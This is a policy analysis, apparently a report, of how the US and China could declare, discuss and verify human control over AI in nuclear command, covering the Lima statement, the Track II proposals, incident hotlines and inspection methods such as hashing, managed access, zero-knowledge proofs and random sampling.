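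China's defence ministry said in March that all "relevant" weapon systems must be under human control, the phrase Beijing has used since 2021. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that the spokesperson was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted use of their AI, so the remark was partly a criticism of the United States. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it ensures "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia's wording is no more precise than China's, but governments could conveniently include regular statements on AI in the national reports they submit to these conferences.

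A better declaration would go through nuclear command stage by stage. Much of this could be public without revealing anything an attacker needs.

| Stage | A useful public statement | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Warning assessment | Officers see satellite and radar readings separately before reporting an attack | What each sensor can detect |
| Choice of option | The leader can see options that the software did not recommend | The options and their targets |
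| Authorisation | A person must give the order after the warning arrives | Codes and the leader's location |
| Termination | A person can stop any launch that has not yet happened | The networks that carry the order |

The statement on authorisation would be the hardest to make, because a government that admits it has no automatic retaliation system could invite a strike on its leadership. It could leave the statement out, but its rival would notice and might assume that such a system exists.

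Other governments could not confirm such a declaration by reading it, but later evidence could contradict it. If China declared that its officers see each sensor separately, and a Chinese engineer then published a paper on a warning centre that displays only one combined score, Washington would have a specific discrepancy to raise. The Lima statement is too general to be contradicted in this way. The danger with a more specific declaration is that the software changes after publication and nobody updates the text.

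*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial in *Arms Control Today* (Kimball, 2026), proposes requiring military officials in the nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on what they have done to reduce the risks. Independent audits would check that they follow best practice. The editorial doesn't specify who would carry out the audits or which stages of command they would cover.

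The United States already has suitable auditors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that a system coordinating American nuclear forces still ran on 1970s computers and eight-inch floppy disks, so it could presumably also publish whether warning officers have a second source of information. China's nearest equivalent is the audit office of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and to which the office answers. It could examine the software, but Americans would have little reason to trust a favourable result.

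Audits would still be worth having in both countries, because an auditor could catch gradual changes that leaders never hear about. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for similar reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The United States held one in the early 1990s, when a panel led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick looked for ways that nuclear weapons might be used without authorization. Experts usually credit the panel with the rule that submarine crews need a code from outside the submarine before they can fire.

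An audit can also give false assurance. If the auditors apply only the human-act standard, any system that requires someone to press a button will pass, so they would also need to test the refusal standard with planted false alarms. Perry World House points out that AI's commercial origins help with auditing, since some testing standards are already public and governments could cite them without opening a classified programme.

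The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* argues that steps one side takes alone could prompt the other to respond, particularly if they carry little domestic political risk. The history of the Lima statement supports this only in part. The United States published its commitment in 2022 and invited China to match it, and two years later Xi affirmed a much narrower sentence. The United States would lose little by issuing a detailed declaration, though China's reply might be similarly limited.

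### What experts could tell each other

The main unofficial forum is a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since 2019. It is a Track II dialogue, meaning that experts take part without speaking for their governments. The participants decided to have two parallel lists of definitions, one by each side, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. Two lists are better than one agreed list for finding out where the sides differ, because a compromise definition can hide the difference.

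In September 2026 the dialogue published two papers, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, under the title *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026). *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes three main proposals.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

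Jiang wants explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. They would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. In the same paper, he calls for a shared definition of human control. He had already acknowledged in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that defining it needs more research on how militaries actually use AI.

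Jiang also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. The first country could use the hotline to explain that its response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The rules on cyberattacks would cover AI attacks on a rival's command network, which both the Lima statement and the American commitment of 2022 leave out. They would also be slightly easier to check than the Lima statement, because the victim may find traces of the intrusion in its own computers. But those traces would not show whether a person or a program gave the order. Sisson's rule would allow an attack that a human had approved, so the attacker could always claim human approval.

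A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would avoid this problem, since the victim would no longer have to prove who decided. But it would be harder to agree on, because intelligence services want to get into the same networks to spy, and an intruder reading messages may look just like one preparing to block them.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and experts disagree about where to start. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written for the same dialogue, treats mutually recognised red lines as critical. Another Brookings paper, on the risks of AI models generally, sets out "much more modest expectations". It recommends starting with frequent meetings of technical specialists from government agencies and leaving red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. The order matters less for nuclear weapons, because Biden and Xi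 already agreed on one red line in Lima. The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) suggested before Trump's visit to Beijing in May that he reaffirm that red line and move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level.

Officials at that level could brief each other on procedure. An American officer might explain how a warning travels from a radar station to the president, which people can stop it on the way, and how crews train to question an alarm, and a Chinese officer would do the same. Such briefings could reveal that one side has no rule for what officers should do when the software and the radar disagree. Inconsistent answers over several years would also be informative. But the briefers would follow a script, and they might not know what engineers had changed since their last posting.

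A tabletop exercise, in which both sides talk through an imaginary crisis, is harder to script. The organisers could use Jiang's example of a defensive program that disrupts the rival's network, and run it once with a hotline message and once without. If the American players treated a warning as unconfirmed while the Chinese players treated it as an attack, the two governments would learn something important about how each understands human control. Players who know their rival is watching may behave more cautiously than they would in a real crisis. An exercise on paper also tests only their judgement, not the software they would use.

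The engineers could usefully discuss Kimball's "firebreaks", which are automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Each side could describe in general terms where it puts them. The other would still have to trust the description, because a country can remove a software block as easily as it can install one.

### The official dialogue

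According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in New York that September, the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

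*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House published the result late on 25 September. The two countries would have a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese readout quoted by Lonergan still uses "AI". The readout also says only that the two countries "can continue" their dialogue, and the passages she quotes give no date and mention no incident channel.

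The two governments also seem to want different things from the talks. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent stressed risk. He expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing's response three days later stressed the development of AI.

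It is unclear whether the session due by November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there on 19 November as the promised session. AsiaOne's version of the interview he gave the next day covers the understanding on military AI but doesn't mention a separate session. There is also no public sign that officials discussed nuclear command, and the agenda Bessent set out beforehand was mostly about commercial models.

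Bessent and He are both economic officials. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, so it could address the two subjects together. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for them. If officials from these offices attend the next session, that will be a better sign than another statement from Bessent and He.

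The incident channel is just as undefined. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Lonergan argues that these arrangements should be judged as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the rivals more transparent to each other and improve communication enough to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks it would be wrong to judge them as arms control, since they don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them. Both governments have a reason to want a lower risk of escalation because both worry about AI in nuclear decisions. China's 2021 position paper warned that military AI could deepen strategic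 miscalculation.

This standard is fair and can be applied strictly. Holding talks on schedule with military officers present would count as progress, as would using a channel for a minor incident, but neither would show who controls a launch. An incident report might come closer. If China told the United States that officers had checked the radar and rejected a warning program's false alarm, Washington would have an example of people overruling a machine. However, it would hear only about the incidents Beijing chose to report, and a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction.

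### Unanswered calls

The strongest reason to doubt the channel is that China has often not answered. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. The two defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008, but when the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

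According to AsiaOne, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes this to the structure of the Chinese state as well as to political displeasure. She says junior officers can't take the initiative with Americans, and nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which "may take days if not longer". A false missile warning would leave only minutes to respond. An unanswered call might even make matters worse, because the caller could take the silence as confirmation of an attack.

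One reply is that governments need to practise before a crisis. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. It argues that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in them. China weakened this precedent by cancelling the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, so they were not available during the balloon crisis.

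In an AI incident, China would often be the one making the call. In 2023 Beijing had little to gain from picking up the phone to hear a complaint. But if a Chinese program got out of control and disrupted American networks, Beijing would badly want Washington to know that it was an accident. China has shown that it can send this kind of message when it has time to prepare. It gave the United States some advance notice of its long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice.

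An accident leaves no time to prepare, so Freeman's point about hierarchy still applies. The two governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on short standard messages in advance, such as "we are investigating a malfunction", and authorising duty officers to send them without asking anyone. They could also test the line, as American and Soviet operators did every hour on their hotline, and log how long each reply took. The log would be one of the few pieces of hard evidence available to both sides, though only about how the channel works outside a crisis.

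## What an inspection of command systems would require

No government is known to have let a rival inspect its nuclear command system, and no treaty provides for it. Even the older inspections of missiles and bombers under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and Perry World House notes that the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. An inspection of human control would have to use tools that researchers developed for other purposes, mainly dismantling warheads and monitoring AI data centres.

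Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can't detect software, and inspectors on site can't tell what a computer is doing unless they view the code it is actually running, and a determined host could disguise that code's purpose. This argument is strong against a rule such as "no AI in early warning", but weaker against a rule that a missile must stay inert until a person acts, because inspectors can check part of the latter without trusting the computer.

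An inspection of command systems would require the two governments to agree on a claim to verify, declare every path to launch, let inspectors examine the point where a person acts, prove which software is running, detect later changes and settle disputes. A mistake at an early step would undermine all the later ones.

### The claim to be tested

Inspectors need a claim that evidence could contradict. One candidate is that no equipment can launch a nuclear weapon unless an authorised person has acted after the warning that prompted the launch. Engineers can test this on a diagram. They draw a point for every sensor, clock, computer and switch that can pass on a signal, and a line for every connection, all the way to the missiles. They then delete each point where a person has to act after the warning, but keep any switch that someone can set months in advance. If an unbroken route to a missile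 remains, the claim is false.

The governments could instead ban AI from part of the system. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) is the closest published design for checking that a human is in the loop. It suggests looking for the specialised chips that run AI quickly. Mittelsteadt concedes that this is a blunt test, since ordinary processors can also run AI, only more slowly. A ban on AI would still permit a simple timer that launched missiles by itself.

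A more ambitious claim would cover the quality of human control. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons that lists what human operators must be able to do, including exercise judgement and interrupt or deactivate the system. Inspectors could ask to see an operator deactivate a system, but they have no comparable test for judgement.

The claim is hardest to word for cases where the leader is dead or out of contact, because a truthful answer would reveal whether an automatic retaliation system exists. The governments could limit the claim to times when someone can reach the leader. It would then not cover automatic retaliation, the arrangement most likely to break the pledge, but each side could answer honestly without revealing its plans for losing contact with its leader.

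If the negotiators choose the wrong claim to verify, even a perfect inspection could be useless. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that confirming compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule deals with the danger. It would be a bad sign if both governments accepted a claim without first asking their engineers whether they could meet it.

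### The boundary and the paths to launch

Baker and colleagues separate two tasks: checking that declared activities follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They write about AI projects that occupy thousands of chips for months and so need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. An undeclared launch path in a nuclear command system might need only a computer and a cable, so it would be much harder to find.

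The host would first have to define the boundaries of the command system. The narrowest useful definition would run from the place where staff compose a launch order to the missile, and would cover only missiles in silos, whose fixed locations satellites have already found. Submarines would probably be excluded, since an inspection at sea would reveal their locations. But a government that wanted an automatic system could then put it in a force that inspectors never visit. Still, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI agreements, provided that it creates the legal authority and precedents to close the gaps quickly later.

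A complete declaration would also serve as a target list. The host could reduce that risk by handing over only a cryptographic hash of the declaration, which would commit it to the contents without revealing them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the file or find a different file that gives the same string. Even a tiny change to the file changes the string completely. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added to the sentence, the hash begins with ef537f25.

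The host would describe each site on a separate page, hash every page and give the inspectors only the hashes. When they picked a site, the host would reveal its page, and the inspectors would hash it themselves to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Each page would also need a long random number, because otherwise an inspector could guess a short entry and test the guess against the hash.

This method proves that the host hasn't changed its list, but not that the list is complete. A path missing from the list would come to light, if at all, through a discrepancy, such as a cable that wasn't on the plan or an intercepted message to an undeclared station.

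In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors took part in an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the British hosts withheld the building plans for security reasons and described the building's purpose ambiguously. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture and could not identify the routes someone might have used to divert nuclear material. A national command system has far more places to hide things than the single storage facility they inspected.

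### The step where a person acts

Managed access lets foreign inspectors into a secret site under rules agreed beforehand. The host decides what to cover from view, who escorts the inspectors and which instruments they may use, but it must leave enough visible for them to verify what they came to check.

In June 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed inspecting the dismantlement of a nuclear weapon (Norway and the United Kingdom, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, 2010). To avoid spreading weapon secrets, they swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed country dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The hosts collected phones and watches, covered sensitive equipment, escorted the inspectors and checked their notes before they left.

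After several days, the inspectors were highly confident that the objects they had been shown had gone through the declared process. The hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, but they may have been overconfident, since the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements unsupervised.

Managed access would suit the room where a launch crew works. The host could cover the code documents and the communications equipment but leave the keys and switches in view. In American launch centres, the switches are too far apart for one person to turn them all. The US Air Force already tests launch equipment at its missile bases by having crews turn their keys while the missiles are unable to fire. Inspectors could watch such a test, ask one officer not to turn a key, and see whether the system stayed inactive.

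Covered equipment would be a bigger problem than it was in the warhead exercise, where inspectors could sweep a room with radiation detectors. These pick up plutonium under a cloth unless someone has shielded it, but no detector can show whether a covered cabinet contains a way to bypass the keys. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors treat any parts of the system the host keeps closed, or "quarantine zones", as if AI controlled them. They would examine only the "verification zone" around the weapon and a simple checkpoint at its edge, which would accept a command to fire only from a human source.

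This is the most promising idea for nuclear command, because inspectors would have to understand only one small gate instead of a whole network. But Mittelsteadt developed it for machines such as armed drones and presents it as a starting point for engineers, not a tested method. Governments would also have to redesign existing systems, because many of their parts are too closely connected to separate cleanly.

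An information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only whether it passes, could help inspectors check the gate. In the 2009 exercise, a detector measured gamma rays from a sealed container, compared them with the pattern expected from cobalt, lit a green or red lamp, and erased the data. The inspectors used it successfully four times. Britain and Norway later tested an improved version on real plutonium, but in 2015 they still described it as a research tool. At a launch centre, a similar device might check whether a launch signal could leave the room before the crew turned their keys, without revealing the signal.

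The host would fear that such a device recorded secrets, and the inspectors would fear that the host had rigged the lamp. The British and Norwegian teams designed theirs together and built it from ordinary parts that inspectors could ask to have swapped out and then examine. During the exercise, though, they only pretended to authenticate the equipment.

A green lamp also could not show that the object in the container was a bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem". A command inspection would have the same problem if the host showed a launch centre that worked as declared but was not the one that controlled the missiles.

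Inspectors would need to see how a launch order is produced as well as how a launch centre carries it out, because the Lima statement covers the decision to give the order. If software composed a valid order, the launch crew would authenticate it and turn their keys, and every switch would work as declared. A test might show that the equipment that issues orders can't produce a valid one until someone enters the leader's code. But this equipment holds some of a government's most valuable secrets, and the government might well refuse inspectors access to it even if it opened its missile fields to them.

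The nearest precedent suggests that governments would share some data with foreign officers but keep them out of operational centres. For a few weeks around 1 January 2000, Russian officers watched US missile-warning data alongside Americans in Colorado, because both governments feared that the date change would cause computer errors. They worked in a building set up for the purpose rather than in the warning centre.

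### Comparing equipment without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in those buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from a bag.

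Alice could rig one pair to hide a difference between the bags, but Bob would leave that pair until last only one time in ten. If they repeated the procedure three times, she would get away with it once in a thousand.

To check whether a warhead matches a reference warhead, inspectors shine neutrons at each and count how many reach a set of detectors. In the 2012 version of this method, each detector counts from 0 to 7 and then starts again. If the host secretly sets a detector to 5 and the measurement adds 4, it shows 1, which doesn't reveal the measured count to anyone who doesn't know the starting number. The host uses the same secret settings for both warheads, so subtracting one set of readings from the other exposes any difference between them. In computer simulations, this revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

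The same researchers' better-known paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), also relied on calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then demonstrated a version without electronics in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their system could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports another successful experiment, in which a filter of additional material masked what the object was made of.

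Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons, and found serious practical limits. A match proves little unless one of the objects is known to be a real warhead, since a host could present a row of identical empty containers. Each measurement might take hours, so inspectors could not repeat it as freely as a computer can repeat a calculation. A failed test could also reveal some of the information it is meant to protect.

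Most methods for inspecting warheads don't carry over to command systems. Warheads of one type are supposed to be identical and to stay the same for years, whereas each command post is different and its software keeps changing. Zero-knowledge proofs also exist for software, but a proof about a particular program doesn't show that the launch computer is running it.

The inspector's last-minute choice does carry over, and Marleau and colleagues consider it one of the most valuable parts of the proposal. Suppose the host makes ten supposedly identical circuit boards for a launch console. The inspectors pick nine to take apart and watch a technician install the tenth. If the host had tampered with one board, and the inspectors could recognise the tampering, they would have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. The inspectors would learn how the board works, so it would have to be a simple part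 with no secrets in its design.

### The software that is running

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into binary code, which the machine runs but people can hardly read. Inspectors would have to confirm that the source code is acceptable, that the binary was compiled from it, and that the launch computer is running that binary.

Inspectors could read the source code in a secure room at the host's site. To check that the program on the launch computer was compiled from that code, they would need a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because the compiler adds details such as the time, so the developers would have to remove those differences. The inspectors would then compile the code,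 hash the result and compare it with the hash of the program on the launch computer. The developers of Debian, a free operating system, already use reproducible builds for most of their software, but they can publish their code and let anyone repeat the work.

A compiler can also add code that appears nowhere in the source, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984. Because of the gap between source and binary, the British and Norwegian engineers wrote the software for their information barrier twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in assembly code, which is much closer to binary. They wanted to find out which version would be easier to authenticate.

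An altered computer could report the hash of the approved program while running a different one, so a separate device would have to read its memory. The host would then have to let a rival's device, or a jointly designed one, be connected to a launch computer. Both the host and the inspectors would have to trust the chips inside that device. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey published this year that found no single technique could rule out chip tampering by a highly capable adversary.

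Cankaya and colleagues' design, for AI data centres, doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Every cable between the computers and the outside world passes through a device that hashes the traffic. The hashes travel to the inspectors along an optical fibre, and a splitter in the fibre sends the host an identical copy, so the host can check that nothing else is leaving. The inspectors can later pick hashes at random, and the host has to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

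The design is meant to stop a data centre from secretly sending out large amounts of data, such as the results of a forbidden project. A launch command can be very short, so a leak too small to matter in a data centre could be enough to start a war. The design also depends on separate physical monitoring to rule out hidden connections. And at a command post, a rival might be able to tell from the amount of traffic alone when the other side had gone on alert.

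Other recent work on verifying AI agreements has the same mismatch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialised AI chips and leaves ordinary processors, which could run a warning program, to further research. Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because physical access to a data centre can often make up for missing technology. But physical access is what governments are least willing to give inspectors of nuclear command systems.

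Machine learning makes inspection even harder. Inspectors can use a hash to check that nobody has changed a model, but they could not predict from the millions of numbers inside it how it would respond to an unusual warning. Inspection would also expose the host's code to a rival, who might find weaknesses in it.

### Changes after the inspectors leave

Mittelsteadt warns that a host could alter its software immediately after an inspection. On physical equipment, inspectors use seals to show whether anyone has gained access, though the seals don't prevent it. In the 2009 exercise, inspectors mixed glitter into glue, put it on seals supplied by the hosts and photographed the random pattern, which would be very hard to copy. Later they compared the seals with the photographs. Some seals had peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. On a launch console,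 seals could protect a cabinet or an unused socket, but they wouldn't reveal an update that arrived through an authorised cable.

For software, repeated hashing serves the same purpose as the photograph. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that occasionally hashes the code and broadcasts the result. Another proposal is to monitor the faint radiation that electronics emit while running code, because a change in the code may change the radiation. A government would be very unlikely to allow either method next to its launch computers, because the first transmits from inside a command post and the second picks up signals that might carry secrets.

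Every legitimate repair changes the hash too, so the host would have to report each update and let inspectors read the new code. Reporting a security repair in advance would tell its rival that a weakness existed, but if the host waited a week, nobody outside would know what had been running in the meantime. That delay might be acceptable for maintenance software, but it is riskier for launch software because an altered version might need to work only once.

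It would be better to make the gate so simple that it rarely needs updating. A key-operated circuit can stay the same for decades while engineers replace the computers around it. Inspectors would still have to return regularly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding kind of audit, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

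### Suspicions and disputes

Inspectors would eventually find a broken seal or a mismatched hash. If they checked 1,000 seals a year and 1 per cent peeled or cracked by themselves, they would find about ten broken seals a year even if nobody cheated. A mismatched hash would be just as ambiguous, because correcting one typing error in the code changes the hash as completely as adding a hidden launch function.

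The host would need a fixed time in which to explain, and a joint commission of specialists, like the one under New START, could examine the explanation. It is harder to decide what should happen if the two sides still disagree. If inspectors could then demand to go anywhere, they could use a suspicion as an excuse for spying, but a host that could always refuse could hide cheating. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation. That is reasonable for a commercial data centre, but even an honest government has good reasons to keep a rival out of its command bunker.

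Marleau and colleagues suggest that a host government might occasionally fail a test on purpose to keep its rival uncertain. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons. Similarly, a government might want its rival to suspect that it had an automatic nuclear retaliation system even if it had none.

Inspectors may learn more from people than from equipment. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively ready because they need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work when staff are loyal or can lie convincingly. A Chinese or American officer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden launch system would risk a long prison sentence, or worse. Ordinary interviews might still turn up contradictions, for example if two officers at the same post gave different answers about who can stop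 an order.

Mittelsteadt quotes a well-known test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, which says verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Limits on missiles can pass this test because extra missiles take a long time to build, but limits on launch software might not, because a government could switch to automatic launch during a crisis and use it the same day.

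### What sampling can catch

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they would choose some sites at random. The United States has 45 launch control centres for its land-based missiles, one for every ten silos. Suppose a host with that many centres has altered three of them and the inspectors visit ten. They miss all three only if the altered centres are among the 35 they don't visit, and the probability of that is

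(35 ÷ 45) × (34 ÷ 44) × (33 ÷ 43) ≈ 0.46

The chance of visiting at least one altered centre is therefore about 54 per cent. If the host has altered only one centre, the chance of visiting it is 10 in 45, or 22 per cent.

| Centres visited | Chance of finding one if 1 is altered | Chance of finding one if 3 are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 54% |
| 20 | 44% | 84% |
| 28 | 62% | 95% |
| 43 | 96% | 100% |

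Repeated visits raise the chance of detection. If the alterations stay in place and inspectors draw a new random sample of ten centres every year, after three years they will have had a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one altered centre if there are three, and a 53 per cent chance if there is only one. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every alteration they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of detection in one round falls from 54 to 30 per cent when three centres are altered, and from 22 to 11 per cent when one is.

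Sampling the centres can't detect a change made at a central point. If the altered software is at the headquarters that composes launch orders, inspectors could visit all 45 centres without finding anything. They also can't select an undeclared path, because it isn't on the list they choose from. A bigger sample doesn't help if the host installs the altered software the day after inspectors leave and restores the declared version before they return.

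Random checks work much better against violations that leave many traces. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a data centre misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it, because 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96. A busy data centre produces enough records for inspectors to make that many checks easily. An automatic launch system, however, might do nothing unusual until it launched.

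### Which kinds of control an inspection could confirm

Of the three standards of human control, the human-act standard is the easiest to check. With good access, inspectors could establish that the missiles at the launch centres they visited stayed inert until people acted, at least on the day of the visit. They could be fairly confident of this if the gate was a simple circuit, but much less confident if it depended on software. They could not rule out a launch path that the host hadn't declared. To confirm that a human had also made the decision behind the order, they would need access to the rooms that governments have most reason to keep closed.

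Observed drills could provide some evidence on the refusal standard, which requires that people have the time and authority to say no. The host could prepare ten warning scenarios, several of them false alarms, and let the inspectors pick one on the morning of the drill. The officers would not know which scenario the inspectors had picked. The host would want to hide exactly how fast it can respond, so an information barrier could show a green lamp if the officers had at least an agreed number of minutes to decide.

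Officers in a drill would know that foreign inspectors were watching, and rejecting a false alarm is easier when no real missiles could be on their way. A good result would therefore be weak evidence of how they would act in a real crisis. A bad result would be more informative, because officers who accepted every false alarm in front of inspectors would probably do no better unobserved.

Inspection could establish very little about independence, which requires that people have information that did not come through the same AI. Lin describes a command chain in which AI does everything from processing sensor data to giving the leader a confident recommendation. That chain would pass an inspection of the launch controls because the leader still gives the order. Inspectors could confirm that a warning officer has a direct line to a radar station and ask the officer to call it. But to tell whether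 the person who answered was reading from the same software, they would have to trace how data move through the warning system, and few governments would let a rival do that. Lin's pessimism is therefore justified for the uses of AI that governments are most likely to adopt, but it goes too far for the launch switch.
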